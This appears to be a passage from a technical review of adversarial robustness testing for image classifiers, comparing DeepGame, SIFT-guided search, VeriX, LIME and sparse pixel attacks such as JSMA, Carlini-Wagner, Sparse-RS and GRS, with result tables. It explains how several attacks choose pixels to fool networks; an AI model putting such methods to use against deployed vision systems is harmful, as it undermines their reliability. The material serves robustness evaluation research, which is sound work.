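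The program therefore has to stop at a limited depth, and the search up to that depth gives the lower bound. If no combination of up to three changes in the grass causes an error, the radius of the grass is at least 4, and so is feature robustness, however weak the other features are. An upper bound on feature robustness requires an error in every feature. For the maximum safe radius, one error is enough for an upper bound, but a lower bound has to cover the whole image. Both measures extend from the grid to the images in between under the same Lipschitz condition, with the same error of half a diagonal.

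Tree search supplies the upper bound, but it suits this game less well than the cooperative one. In Wu's description, the rule for choosing branches favours short distances even on player I's turns. If playouts in the cat photograph ended at distances of 3, 4, 3 and 5, the grass would get only about 18% of the visits in the long run, although it alone determines the answer. The playouts also pick features at random, so a better player I might have avoided the errors they find. The upper bound is therefore only an estimate until the tree itself covers player I's alternatives.

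### A ship and a traffic sign

Wu and colleagues ran the competitive game on a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten features. The upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 in L2 distance. Changing about 306 of the picture's 3,072 values, or roughly a tenth of them, by 0.1 each gives a distance of 1.75. Moving just three values from one end of their range to the other gives a slightly smaller distance. The bound alone therefore does not distinguish a faint change to a whole feature from a drastic change to a few values.

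In a picture of a traffic sign, at least one feature could not be exploited by any change within the allowed distance. The other features may still have been easy to exploit.

Both experiments grouped dimensions into features by measured sensitivity rather than with SIFT, so the results do not show whether the hull of the ship was easier to exploit than the sea. Grouping by sensitivity also makes a resistant feature more likely, because it puts the least influential dimensions into one group, which player I can then choose. A partition into patches of the scene would usually mix influential and uninfluential dimensions, and might well have given a lower value for the same network and picture.

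### The answer changes with the partition

For the same network and image, feature robustness can depend heavily on how the pixels are divided into features. Suppose an image has four pixels, and the network makes an error exactly when pixels 1 and 4 both change or pixels 2 and 3 both change. The maximum safe radius is 2. If one feature contains pixels 1 and 4 and the other contains 2 and 3, feature robustness is also 2. If the features are instead the left and right halves of the image, neither contains a complete pair, so no change confined to one feature can cause an error.

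Cutting a feature into smaller pieces never lowers feature robustness, because each piece allows fewer changes than the whole. If the whole image is a single feature, feature robustness equals the maximum safe radius. If every dimension is its own feature, one harmless dimension in a corner of the image is enough to push it above d. A tester could therefore raise a network's score by dividing the image more finely.

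This makes networks difficult to compare. Two networks' scores are comparable only if the same partition is used for both, which rules out features based on sensitivity. SIFT zones or a regular grid would work, though the scores will still depend on where the borders fall.

### Explanations built on superpixels

LIME, a widely used method from 2016 for explaining a network's decisions, divides a picture into superpixels, hides random combinations of them and records how the network's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results. A superpixel with a large positive weight supports the label when visible.

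LIME needs only black-box access, but it estimates the typical effect of hiding a whole patch, while a feature's radius depends on the most damaging small change inside the patch. A patch of sky could have almost no weight in LIME and still contain three pixels that cause an error when changed.

LIME's results depend heavily on the choice of superpixels. In a case study with biological images, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) reports that another segmentation algorithm beat LIME's default by about 33%, while tuning the default algorithm's settings improved results by about 37%. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that automatic superpixels can combine parts of different objects, and that a little noise in the image can change them.

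LIME is fairly consistent when the superpixels are held fixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a test with ten explanations for each of 100 images, using the same superpixels but new random samples each time. The rankings of the ten most important superpixels agreed at 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, poor segmentation can also produce consistent explanations. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) compared segmentation methods and found that one called watershed gave relatively stable explanations, but only because it divided the picture too coarsely, into many large segments and a few small ones.

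### Pixels that are enough to fix the label

Formal explanations don't rely on a partition of the image. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for a set of pixels whose values guarantee the network's label, even if every other pixel changes by up to ε.

VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those to which the network seems least sensitive. For each pixel, it uses a verifier to check whether the label could change if that pixel and all those already excluded from the explanation varied by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the label could not change, VeriX excludes the pixel too. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation, and the verifier may also return an altered image with a different label.

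In DeepGame's terms, the released pixels form a feature whose radius under L-infinity is greater than ε. VeriX builds this resistant region, whereas DeepGame tests regions the tester defined in advance. The remaining pixels are not necessarily easy to exploit, because changing one of them may be harmless unless many released pixels also change.

For MNIST digits with ε at 5% of the brightness range, VeriX took about three minutes per image and kept an average of 181 of the 784 pixels. Some of the pixels it kept were in the blank background. A network may depend on the left side of a "2" being black to label it correctly, because white pixels there could make the digit a "0". SIFT is unlikely to put a keypoint in a blank area.

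Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, a method that selects superpixels meant to almost guarantee the label. They pasted each selection onto 1,000 other images, and only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations kept the label every time. They list VeriX at 100% in the same comparison, but its guarantee covers only changes of up to ε. A new background changes the image far more, so the two figures measure different kinds of robustness.

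Formal explanations depend on the order in which pixels are checked, rather than on a partition. VeriX guarantees that no single pixel can be removed from its explanation, but a different order might have produced a smaller one. Choosing the order at random raised the average explanation size for MNIST from 181 pixels to 294. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a better order by calculating how far each pixel could lower the score of the network's predicted label. Their version, VeriX+, also checks pixels in batches. It made explanations for traffic signs up to 38% smaller and cut the time for MNIST by up to 90%.

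Batches need care because, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, note, two features can be irrelevant individually and critical together. The two-pixel error in the cat photograph is a case of this. Their program, FAME, uses bound propagation to limit the combined effect of a whole batch before releasing it. It was much faster than VeriX+ on all four of the networks they compared, and kept fewer pixels on three:

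| Network | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: time | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it can resolve a pixel. Earlier methods keep every such pixel in the explanation, so a large explanation may reflect a slow verifier more than a fragile network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, list the unresolved pixels separately and let them vary in later checks, which makes errors easier to find. They tested this on three MNIST images with a network of 17 million parameters, allowing changes of up to 0.25. The standard method took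 four hours per image, kept 452 pixels on average and found no altered image that the network misclassified. Their method took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels on average. It found a misclassified image for 207 of these and left 249 unresolved.

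## How do the results compare with attacks that choose pixels directly?

Most searches for few-pixel errors choose each pixel by its measured or predicted effect on the network's output, without extracting features. Researchers call these searches sparse attacks because they change few pixels, though they may change each one by a large amount. Wicker and colleagues compared their SIFT-guided search with two sparse attacks from 2015 and 2016. Wu and colleagues later repeated the comparison and got quite different numbers. Newer sparse attacks are much stronger than those two.

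### Adding pixels and removing them

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in 2015. It looks for an error with a particular wrong label and adds changed pixels step by step. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, JSMA uses gradients to predict what would happen if it changed any two pixels p and q together. Let α be the predicted change in the score of the wanted label, and β the predicted change in all the other scores combined. JSMA considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, and it changes the pair with the largest value of

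−α · β

Suppose changing one pair of pixels would raise the target class's score by 0.9 and lower the others by 0.1, while changing another pair would raise it by 0.6 and lower the others by 0.5. The products are 0.09 and 0.30, so JSMA chooses the second pair, whose effects are more balanced. It stops when the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. The search is greedy, so a pixel changed early stays changed even if later changes make it unnecessary.

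Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack removes changes instead. L0 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a pixel counts as one change whether it moves by 0.01 or by 0.9. The attack therefore begins with L2, under which it may change every pixel. For an image x and a change δ, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is positive until the network gives the wanted wrong label, and c balances the two goals. The attack then finds pixels whose changes have little effect on the output, restores their original values and runs again on the remaining pixels. It repeats this until it can no longer cause the error, and returns the last image that worked.

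Both attacks need the network's parameters, but the SIFT-guided search does not. It could therefore be useful to a black-box tester even if it had to change somewhat more pixels.

### The comparison of 2018

Wicker and colleagues ran an untargeted search on 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with a limit of one minute per image. They copied the figures for the other attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper, which includes two versions of JSMA. JSMA-Z takes its gradients from the network's raw scores, and JSMA-F from its softmax outputs.

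| Method | Average L0 distance, MNIST | Average L0 distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SIFT-guided game | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 20 |

Wicker and colleagues concluded that their search clearly beat JSMA but not Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also presented their search as fast, writing that JSMA takes several minutes per image and that Carlini and Wagner's attack is ten times slower than JSMA.

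### The retest

For the DeepGame paper, Wu and colleagues ran all the programs themselves. They trained networks with the same layers as Carlini and Wagner's, used the first 1,000 test images from each collection, and left out any the network already misclassified. Each program had up to ten minutes per image. SafeCV is the software that implements the SIFT-guided method, and L0-TRE and DLV are two other tools from overlapping groups of researchers.

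| Program | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

SafeCV again ranked between Carlini and Wagner's attack and JSMA, but it did much worse than in 2018. On MNIST it needed four times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack, up from 1.7 times. With about 1,000 images, chance would shift SafeCV's average by only about 0.6 pixels. It also lost its speed advantage, running much slower than JSMA on both collections and slower than Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10.

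DeepGame's good results are not evidence for SIFT, because in this test the program grouped dimensions by measured sensitivity. It also used A* instead of Monte Carlo tree search. Wu and colleagues deliberately enlarged the A* heuristic, which finds errors sooner but gives up the lower bound. DeepGame may have beaten Carlini and Wagner's attack partly because Wu and colleagues limited that attack to 100 iterations. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 when they designed their L2 attack, and found that 1,000 usually came close to the best result.

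The DLV results are more encouraging for SIFT. The appendix lists DLV's mode as "sift_twoPlayer", so it probably also used SIFT to guide its search, though it was a different program and had much more time. DLV needed less than half as many pixels as SafeCV on both datasets, and it equalled Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10. SafeCV's poor results may therefore be due as much to the program or its settings as to the keypoints.

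### Why the two tables disagree

The 2018 table combines measurements from different networks and different images. Wicker and colleagues trained their networks with example code from the Keras software library, while Carlini and Wagner had used their own. The 2018 paper also describes its MNIST network inconsistently, giving it two convolutional layers in the main text and four in the appendix. If one network is easier to fool than another, a difference between two attacks in the table may be due to the networks rather than the attacks.

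The borrowed figures also come from targeted attacks, the only kind that Carlini and Wagner ran. Their nearest equivalent to an untargeted search is the "best case", the result for the easiest wrong label. They point out that an image the network already mislabels counts as needing no change in the best case. Their CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the images would count as zero. If the borrowed 5.8 is a best-case figure, the average for the other images was 7.25. The retest excluded mislabelled images and its figure was only 3.52, so correcting for the zeros widens the gap between the two tables.

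Short searches probably explain part of SafeCV's decline. It used an average of 12 seconds per MNIST image of the ten minutes allowed, so its own settings must have ended most of the searches. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues chose the option "white_manipulation". If its name is accurate, the program could only turn pixels white, whereas the published method can also turn them black. JSMA's MNIST average also rose, from between 17 and 20 to 33.86, which is closer to the 40 that Papernot and colleagues originally reported.

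The CIFAR-10 comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. According to a footnote in the 2018 paper, Carlini and Wagner's figures count pixels and all the others count dimensions. Each move in the SIFT-guided game sets all three channels of a pixel, so nine dimensions could be as few as three pixels. The true number is probably close to three, since few channel values in a photograph start at exactly 0 or 1. The SIFT-guided search would then have changed fewer pixels than Carlini and Wagner's 5.8, contrary to what Wicker and colleagues concluded.

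The retest counts pixels for every program, and SafeCV's result is 9.19 pixels. That is about three times as many as in 2018 if the footnote is right, but almost exactly the same if the earlier 9 was already in pixels. The published figures fit either explanation. A difference in units cannot explain why the average doubled on MNIST, because a pixel there has only one dimension.

Both tables also leave out how often each program failed. A program that fails on difficult images can have a lower average than one that succeeds on them with many changes. The ranking on MNIST is still fairly credible because it was the same in both tests, but the 2018 ranking on CIFAR-10 is not.

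### Random search without features

A much simpler black-box search later did better than many attacks that use gradients. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) limits the attack to k pixels and starts by changing k random ones, setting each channel to either 0 or 1. At every step it swaps some of these pixels for new random ones. It keeps the swap only if this lowers the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

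Sparse-RS needs the network's scores, whereas the SIFT-guided search can work with the label alone. The scores let Sparse-RS build on changes that bring an image closer to being misclassified without yet changing its label. The SIFT-guided search does not reward such changes, which probably makes Sparse-RS more efficient.

Croce and colleagues tested VGG-16-BN, a close relative of the VGG16 network on which Wicker and colleagues had found errors by changing 113 to 287 pixels. With 50 pixels and up to 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the network's error rate to 98.2%, including images it got wrong without any attack. The best white-box attack in the comparison reached 87.0%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image the network had labelled correctly, and half of these took 25 queries or fewer. The networks are not identical, and the SIFT-guided search had only four examples, but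 those examples probably changed far more pixels than were needed to cause an error.

The same paper shows how much it can matter whether an attack's limit counts pixels or channel values. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L2 attacks, the error rate was 85.7% when the attack could change up to 24 pixels and 63.4% when it could change up to 24 channel values. Croce and colleagues treat these as separate problems and say the results are not directly comparable.

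### Stronger attacks since 2024

Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) uses gradients to adjust both the pixel values and a weight for each pixel that governs whether it is changed. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) combines two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS in a test called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations, and an image moves on to the next attack only if the previous one failed. The network passes the test on an image only if all three attacks fail.

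Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead look for the smallest change to each image. They replace the L0 count with a smooth approximation that has a gradient:

δ₁² / (δ₁² + σ) + δ₂² / (δ₂² + σ) + …

σ-zero uses σ = 0.001, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Gradient descent on the sum of these values tends to leave many tiny changes, so σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the classifier still gets the image wrong and lowers it otherwise.

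*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced gradient-guided random search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the result improves, but it uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try and whether to set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1. It standardises the predicted benefit of each possible swap to a score z, and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T). For pixels to add, T is 4, so a pixel four standard deviations above the average is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. For pixels to drop, T is 1 because the gradient predicts the effect of removing a pixel more reliably than the effect of adding one, and the factor rises to 55.

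The paper reports robust accuracy, the percentage of all test images that the network still labels correctly after the attack. Lower values mean a stronger attack. These are some of its results, with 10,000 iterations or queries for each attack:

| Network | Pixel budget | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 6.8% | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
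| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 7.2% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 10.9% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 61.4% | 85.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 5.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks (XCiT) | 50 | 40.3% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

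Changing ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, is enough to make an ordinary network misclassify almost every image. In 17 of 18 main settings, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it, and it needed less than half of sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation. When the program accepted every swap without checking its actual result, the network still classified 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images correctly.

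σ-zero does badly in most of this table, yet in their own tests Cinà and colleagues found that it beat Sparse-RS and sPGD in 17 of 18 settings. They gave σ-zero and sPGD 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000, which leaves a random search less time to improve. They also counted channel values instead of pixels. An attack that minimises channel values may change one channel in each of many pixels, and so use up a pixel budget quickly. The goals differ too, because σ-zero tries to shrink the change while its rivals are free to spend the whole budget.

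### Networks trained against sparse attacks

Developers can make a network more resistant by attacking it during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. How well this works depends heavily on the quality of the training attack. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained networks against sPGD with either one step or 20, then tested them with sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels. With 20 steps, robust accuracy was 36.2% for the training method sAT and 61.7% for another, sTRADES. With one step, it fell to 0% and 31.0%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to the weaker attack choosing pixels poorly, so that the network learns to resist changes in those places but remains vulnerable elsewhere.

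These networks also show why a tester with full access may still want a black-box attack. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the better version of sPGD left the sAT network with 75.0% robust accuracy, while Sparse-RS brought it down to 35.2%. A tester who relied on sPGD would have overestimated the network's robustness by about 40 points. On this network, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse choices than the others. A search that does not use gradients, such as the SIFT-guided one, does not have this problem.

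### When the tester sees only the label

Some recent attacks use as little information as the SIFT-guided search. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a heavily altered image that already has the wrong label, then restores groups of values to the original. It keeps each restoration only if the label stays wrong. Large groups save queries at first, but smaller ones work better near the end, so a small neural network learns which group size and order to use at each stage.

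On CIFAR-10, RLGPA forced a chosen wrong label on 61% of images while changing at most 1% of the channel values, about 30 of 3,072. SparseEvo, an earlier attack of the same kind, succeeded on 25%. On larger images, with at most 0.5% of the values changed, RLGPA succeeded 75.5% of the time against a ResNet-50 and 73.0% against a vision transformer. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.5% is about 750 values, or 250 whole pixels. These results cannot be compared with SafeCV's 9.19 pixels because Zhou and colleagues count channel values and use targeted attacks.

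The main comparisons for Sparse-RS, σ-zero and GRS do not include a SIFT-guided search, so they don't show how it would perform on the same networks. A fair test would give it the same images, pixel budget and number of queries as an attack like RLGPA. To tell whether a poor result came from the keypoints or the tree search, the test would also need to run the search with random positions in place of the keypoints.

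### An average is not a success rate

The comparisons of 2018 and 2019 report average distances, while most of the newer ones report success within a budget. These measures can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose attack A needs 5 pixels for nine images and 105 for a tenth, while attack B needs 12 for all ten:

| | Average distance | Success with 10 pixels | Success with 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
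| Attack A | 15 | 90% | 90% |
| Attack B | 12 | 0% | 100% |

An attack can change fewer pixels on average than another and still succeed far less often with a budget of 10 pixels. Converting an average into a success rate at a fixed budget requires the individual results. SafeCV's average of 9.19 pixels on CIFAR-10 shows only that somewhere between 18% and nearly 100% of its examples needed ten pixels or fewer.

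Failed attacks also make average distances hard to compare, because the average must either leave them out or give them an arbitrary distance. Cinà and colleagues use the median and count a failure as an infinite distance, which works as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images. But their median also counts images that the network already mislabels, with a distance of zero, so a less accurate network can look easier to attack. Robust accuracy has a similar weakness, because those images lower it just as successful attacks do.

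Time limits affect both measures. An attack that stops at its first error may report a large distance and still succeed within the pixel budget. Continuing to remove unnecessary changes then lowers its average distance without fooling the network on any more images. SafeCV's settings in the retest could therefore have hurt its average distance more than they would have hurt its success rate at, say, 50 pixels.

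### Few large changes or many small ones

We can infer little about L-infinity attacks from a result under L0 because the two distances allow almost entirely different images. A common L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale. An attack within this limit may change all 1,024 pixels, far more than an L0 limit of 20 allows. Turning one black pixel white changes its color values by 1, about 32 times the L-infinity limit, and produces an L2 distance of 1.73, more than three times the common L2 limit of 0.5.

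Training against L-infinity attacks can still help a little against attacks that change a limited number of pixels. In the GRS results for CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 6.0% robust accuracy with 5 changed pixels. A network of similar design trained against L-infinity attacks kept 4.6% with 20, so the attack needed roughly four times as many pixels to do similar damage. On ImageNet the benefit was hard to see. With 20 changed pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 17.2%, and two versions trained against L-infinity attacks kept 20.3% and 16.9%.

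*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) likewise found that networks behaved differently under L0 and L-infinity attacks, and recommends testing with both. A SIFT-guided search that turns pixels black or white covers only the L0 part. The formal version of the game allows small steps, so it could also search for faint changes. But if each move changed only one pixel, spreading those changes over a whole picture would take at least one move per pixel.

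## Does guidance by keypoints help the search?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether keypoints help the search. Wicker and colleagues compared their search with two gradient-based attacks, but not with the same search started from random positions. They argue that SIFT picks out roughly what people notice, and that an image has far fewer keypoints than pixels. They also expect a network to be sensitive to the same structure as a person. In support, they mention a hypothesis that convolutional networks resemble the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins to process what the eyes see.

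### Do people look at keypoints?

Eye trackers record fixations, the points where a viewer's gaze rests. Kienzle et al. (2006), in *Learning an Interest Operator from Human Eye Movements*, write that fixations were one of the original reasons for building detectors that pick out points in an image. People take in detail only during a fixation and are nearly blind while the eye jumps to the next one. If SIFT is a good proxy for human perception, its keypoints should tend to lie where people look.

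Dave, Dubey and Ghanem (2013), in *Do humans fixate on interest points?*, compared the output of SIFT and two other detectors, SURF and MSER, with people's fixations on 1,003 images viewed without a task. They found only a weak correlation, and in one test all three detectors predicted fixations worse than randomly chosen points did.

Kinnunen, Laine-Hernandez and Oittinen (2013), in *Evaluating local feature detectors in salient region detection*, got a better result for SIFT. They used 100 photographs, each viewed by 15 people for three seconds, and 100 abstract or surreal images, each viewed by 12 people for five seconds. For every pixel, they counted how many of a detector's regions covered it, then checked how many of the viewers' fixations fell in the areas with the highest counts. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on their measure, and a perfect prediction would score close to 1.

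| Basis of the prediction | Photographs | Abstract images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations of the other viewers | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| A model trained on eye movements | 0.822 | 0.709 |
| Closeness to the centre of the image | 0.784 | 0.687 |
| SIFT | 0.757 | 0.688 |

SIFT did much better than chance. But on photographs it did slightly worse than a fixed map that gave the most weight to the middle, where photographers tend to put their subject. On abstract images the two did equally well.

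Kinnunen and colleagues think the two studies disagree because Dave and colleagues used only the centre points of randomly selected keypoints, while their own study used every keypoint and the whole area it covers. The saliency distribution in the SIFT-guided test also spreads each keypoint over an area that depends on its size, so it is closer to the Kinnunen study, which had the more favourable result. *Visual saliency from image features* adds some support from a similar detector, SURF. It describes an attention map built from SURF keypoints, and eye-tracking experiments confirmed the map for people searching a scene.

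SIFT is therefore a rough guide to where people look, and calling it a reasonable proxy for human perception somewhat overstates the match. Fixations are also only part of perception. For example, a driver can notice that a light has turned red without looking straight at it.

### Are the exploitable pixels near the keypoints?

Human attention is useful to a tester only if the network's errors cluster in the places people look, and there is reason to doubt that they do. *SIFT-Graph* (2025), which proposes a defence against adversarial examples, relies on SIFT descriptors staying fairly stable under small changes that greatly alter a network's internal activations. A network can thus be very sensitive to changes that barely affect SIFT descriptors. VeriX also showed, with handwritten digits, that blank background, where SIFT tends to find few keypoints, can affect the label.

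Keypoints help the search only if the areas around them contain a higher proportion of exploitable pixels than the rest of the image. Having few keypoints is no advantage in itself. At the densities Lowe reports, an image of 112 by 112 pixels would have roughly 100 to 150 of them, but a plain grid of 10 by 10 blocks would also cut player I's options to 100.

Suppose that 1% of an image's pixels are exploitable, meaning that changing any one of them causes an error. A tester who picks pixels at random needs 100 tries on average. If the areas around the keypoints cover a fifth of the image and contain 40% of the exploitable pixels, picking only from those areas takes 50 tries. If they contain just 10% of the exploitable pixels, it takes 200.

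Guidance has a larger effect when an error requires changing several pixels. If three independent picks must all hit exploitable pixels, random picking takes a million tries on average, good guidance takes 125,000 and bad guidance takes eight million. Bad initial guidance can therefore slow the search by the same factor of eight that good guidance speeds it up, at least until the search learns to correct it.

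On traffic lights, Wicker and colleagues' search found one-pixel errors within eight playouts. This could be because the keypoints guided the search well or because exploitable pixels were common. They do not report how exploitable pixels were distributed, but if one move in 12 caused an error, eight random moves would find one about half the time.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, had already found that such pixels are common. They changed one randomly chosen pixel at a time, checked the label after each change, and often found an error after trying a fraction of an image's pixels. Wicker and colleagues cite this work and call the method efficient in some instances, but they left it out of their comparison.

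They expect the tree search to work from a random start if given more time, but they do not measure how much more. If they are right, the advantage of using SIFT shrinks as the search goes on, so it should matter most when few queries are allowed.

### How much guidance saved in other attacks

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing comparison in *GreedyPixel*. Their attack goes through an image's pixels in a fixed order. At each pixel it tries all eight ways of moving the three channels up or down by a small amount, and keeps the best. The order comes from the gradients of a surrogate, a different network to which the attacker has full access. To measure how much this order helped, they also ran the attack with a random order and with an order based on the target network's gradients. Each attack could use up to 20,000 queries per image.

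| Source of the pixel order | CIFAR-10: average queries | ImageNet: average queries | ImageNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,220 | 14,149 | 54.9% |
| Surrogate network | 1,997 | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| Target network | 1,510 | 7,826 | 86.1% |

All three versions succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. The order given by the best surrogate that Wang and colleagues tried reduced queries by 10% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, while the target's own gradients reduced them by 32% and 45%. SIFT uses no information from any network, so it would be surprising if it saved more queries than a surrogate. However, the attack makes faint changes, and the results might differ for pixels turned fully black or white.

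*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a similar test for sparse attacks, using an early version of GRS, the gradient-guided random search. When the search chose positions uniformly at random instead of by gradient, 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images remained correctly classified. Giving each new pixel a random extreme colour instead of the one indicated by the gradient weakened the attack more, with an increase of 0.9 to 2.5 points. SIFT provides only positions, not colours.

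Guidance can also hinder the search. On three ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, gradient-guided swaps were useful early on but later improved the result 20% to 55% less often than uniform swaps. The search kept returning to the pixels with the highest gradient ranking, which were often poor choices. A SIFT-guided search could waste queries in the same way around a strong keypoint that has no influence on the network.

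The same paper uses a simple model to show how much more a search gains from feedback than from guidance. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, an attack may change 20 pixels at once, and it succeeds once 10 of those are helpful. A search that swaps pixels at random and keeps every swap succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If it keeps only the swaps that bring it closer to an error, it needs about 300 steps. Guidance that made each new pixel twice as likely to be helpful would reduce the 300 steps to about 150.

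This helps explain why Sparse-RS, which uses the network's scores to evaluate every swap, does so well without using the image's content. Its success shows that a search with good feedback can succeed without guidance. Guidance may still help a tester who sees only labels, because a good first guess matters more when there is no feedback on near misses.

### Attacks that take their regions from the image

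Several newer attacks do use the image's content, mostly through superpixels. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) makes faint changes to the whole image, raising or lowering every channel value by at most 4/255. It starts with every value raised, then reverses the change in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time, keeping each reversal that doesn't make the result worse. It visits the superpixels in random order, starting with large ones and moving to smaller ones.

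Oe and colleagues kept this search fixed and varied only the shape of the regions, from equal squares to irregular patches that followed the colours closely. On one ImageNet network, with 500 iterations for each of 5,000 images, compact regions of even colour worked best. This is good evidence that image content can help a black-box search. They also compared the full attack with four others that use squares or rectangles. Across 19 networks, its success rate averaged 2.10 percentage points higher than the best of the other four after 1,000 iterations, and 1.65 points higher after 100. Part of that gain may come from their new search procedure, which the other attacks did not use.

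The result for superpixels doesn't apply to SIFT. Superpixels are useful here because they pick out uniform patches, so one decision can cover many similar pixels. SIFT keypoints instead mark spots that differ from their surroundings, and a search that changes single pixels doesn't benefit from grouping similar ones.

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) also divides the image into superpixels, but uses the network to rank them, estimating each one's importance much as LIME does. It then concentrates its changes on the superpixels that matter most to the label. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it caused an error in 99.6% of cases with an average of 72 queries, including those used for the ranking. EigenBA needed 383 queries, and Square Attack, which changes random squares, needed 1,100. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, SPARC made much smaller changes than the best rival but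 succeeded only 65.7% of the time, against the rival's 99.2%.

The attack by Ho and colleagues saved more than 300 queries per image, but they did not run it with unranked superpixels or with ranked squares. The saving could therefore come from the shape of the regions, the ranking or the way the program distributes its changes. If the ranking is responsible, the useful information came from the network, which SIFT does not use.

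Other attacks also look for regions to which the network is sensitive. *Sensitive region-aware black-box adversarial attacks* (2023) builds a sensitivity map designed to transfer between networks, then uses an evolutionary search to choose among the regions. It reports 96.43% success on ImageNet while changing less than 20% of the pixels, and 100% on CIFAR-10 while changing 30%. It compares these results with attacks that spread changes over the whole picture. In a 224 by 224 image, 20% is about 10,000 pixels, far more than the 50 that Sparse-RS needed against a similar VGG network, although Sparse-RS may change each pixel by any amount. *SeRI* looks for sensitive regions when the attacker sees only the label, again by querying the network.

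The method most similar to the SIFT-guided test is an attack on radar images. In *General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) use keypoints to decide where to change an image and a trained generator network to decide how strong each change should be. On two collections of radar images of targets such as vehicles, their method fooled networks more often than other recent attacks did, and its altered images were also better at fooling other networks. The paper reports these gains as rates of deception, and doesn't show whether the keypoints reduced the number of queries or changed pixels. The generator and its training also differ from those used in the other attacks, so the gains can't be attributed to the keypoints alone. Keypoints may suit radar images better than photographs, because a vehicle on radar often appears as a few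 bright spots on a dull background.

### An experiment that would isolate the value of SIFT

A decisive test would change only the starting distribution and keep the networks, images, permitted moves, search algorithm and number of queries the same.

| Where the search starts | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| SIFT keypoints | How well the published method does |
| Every pixel equally likely | Whether the keypoints help at all |
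| A single bell-shaped curve at the centre | Whether SIFT does more than favour the middle |
| SIFT keypoints from a different photograph | Whether the keypoints have to match the picture |
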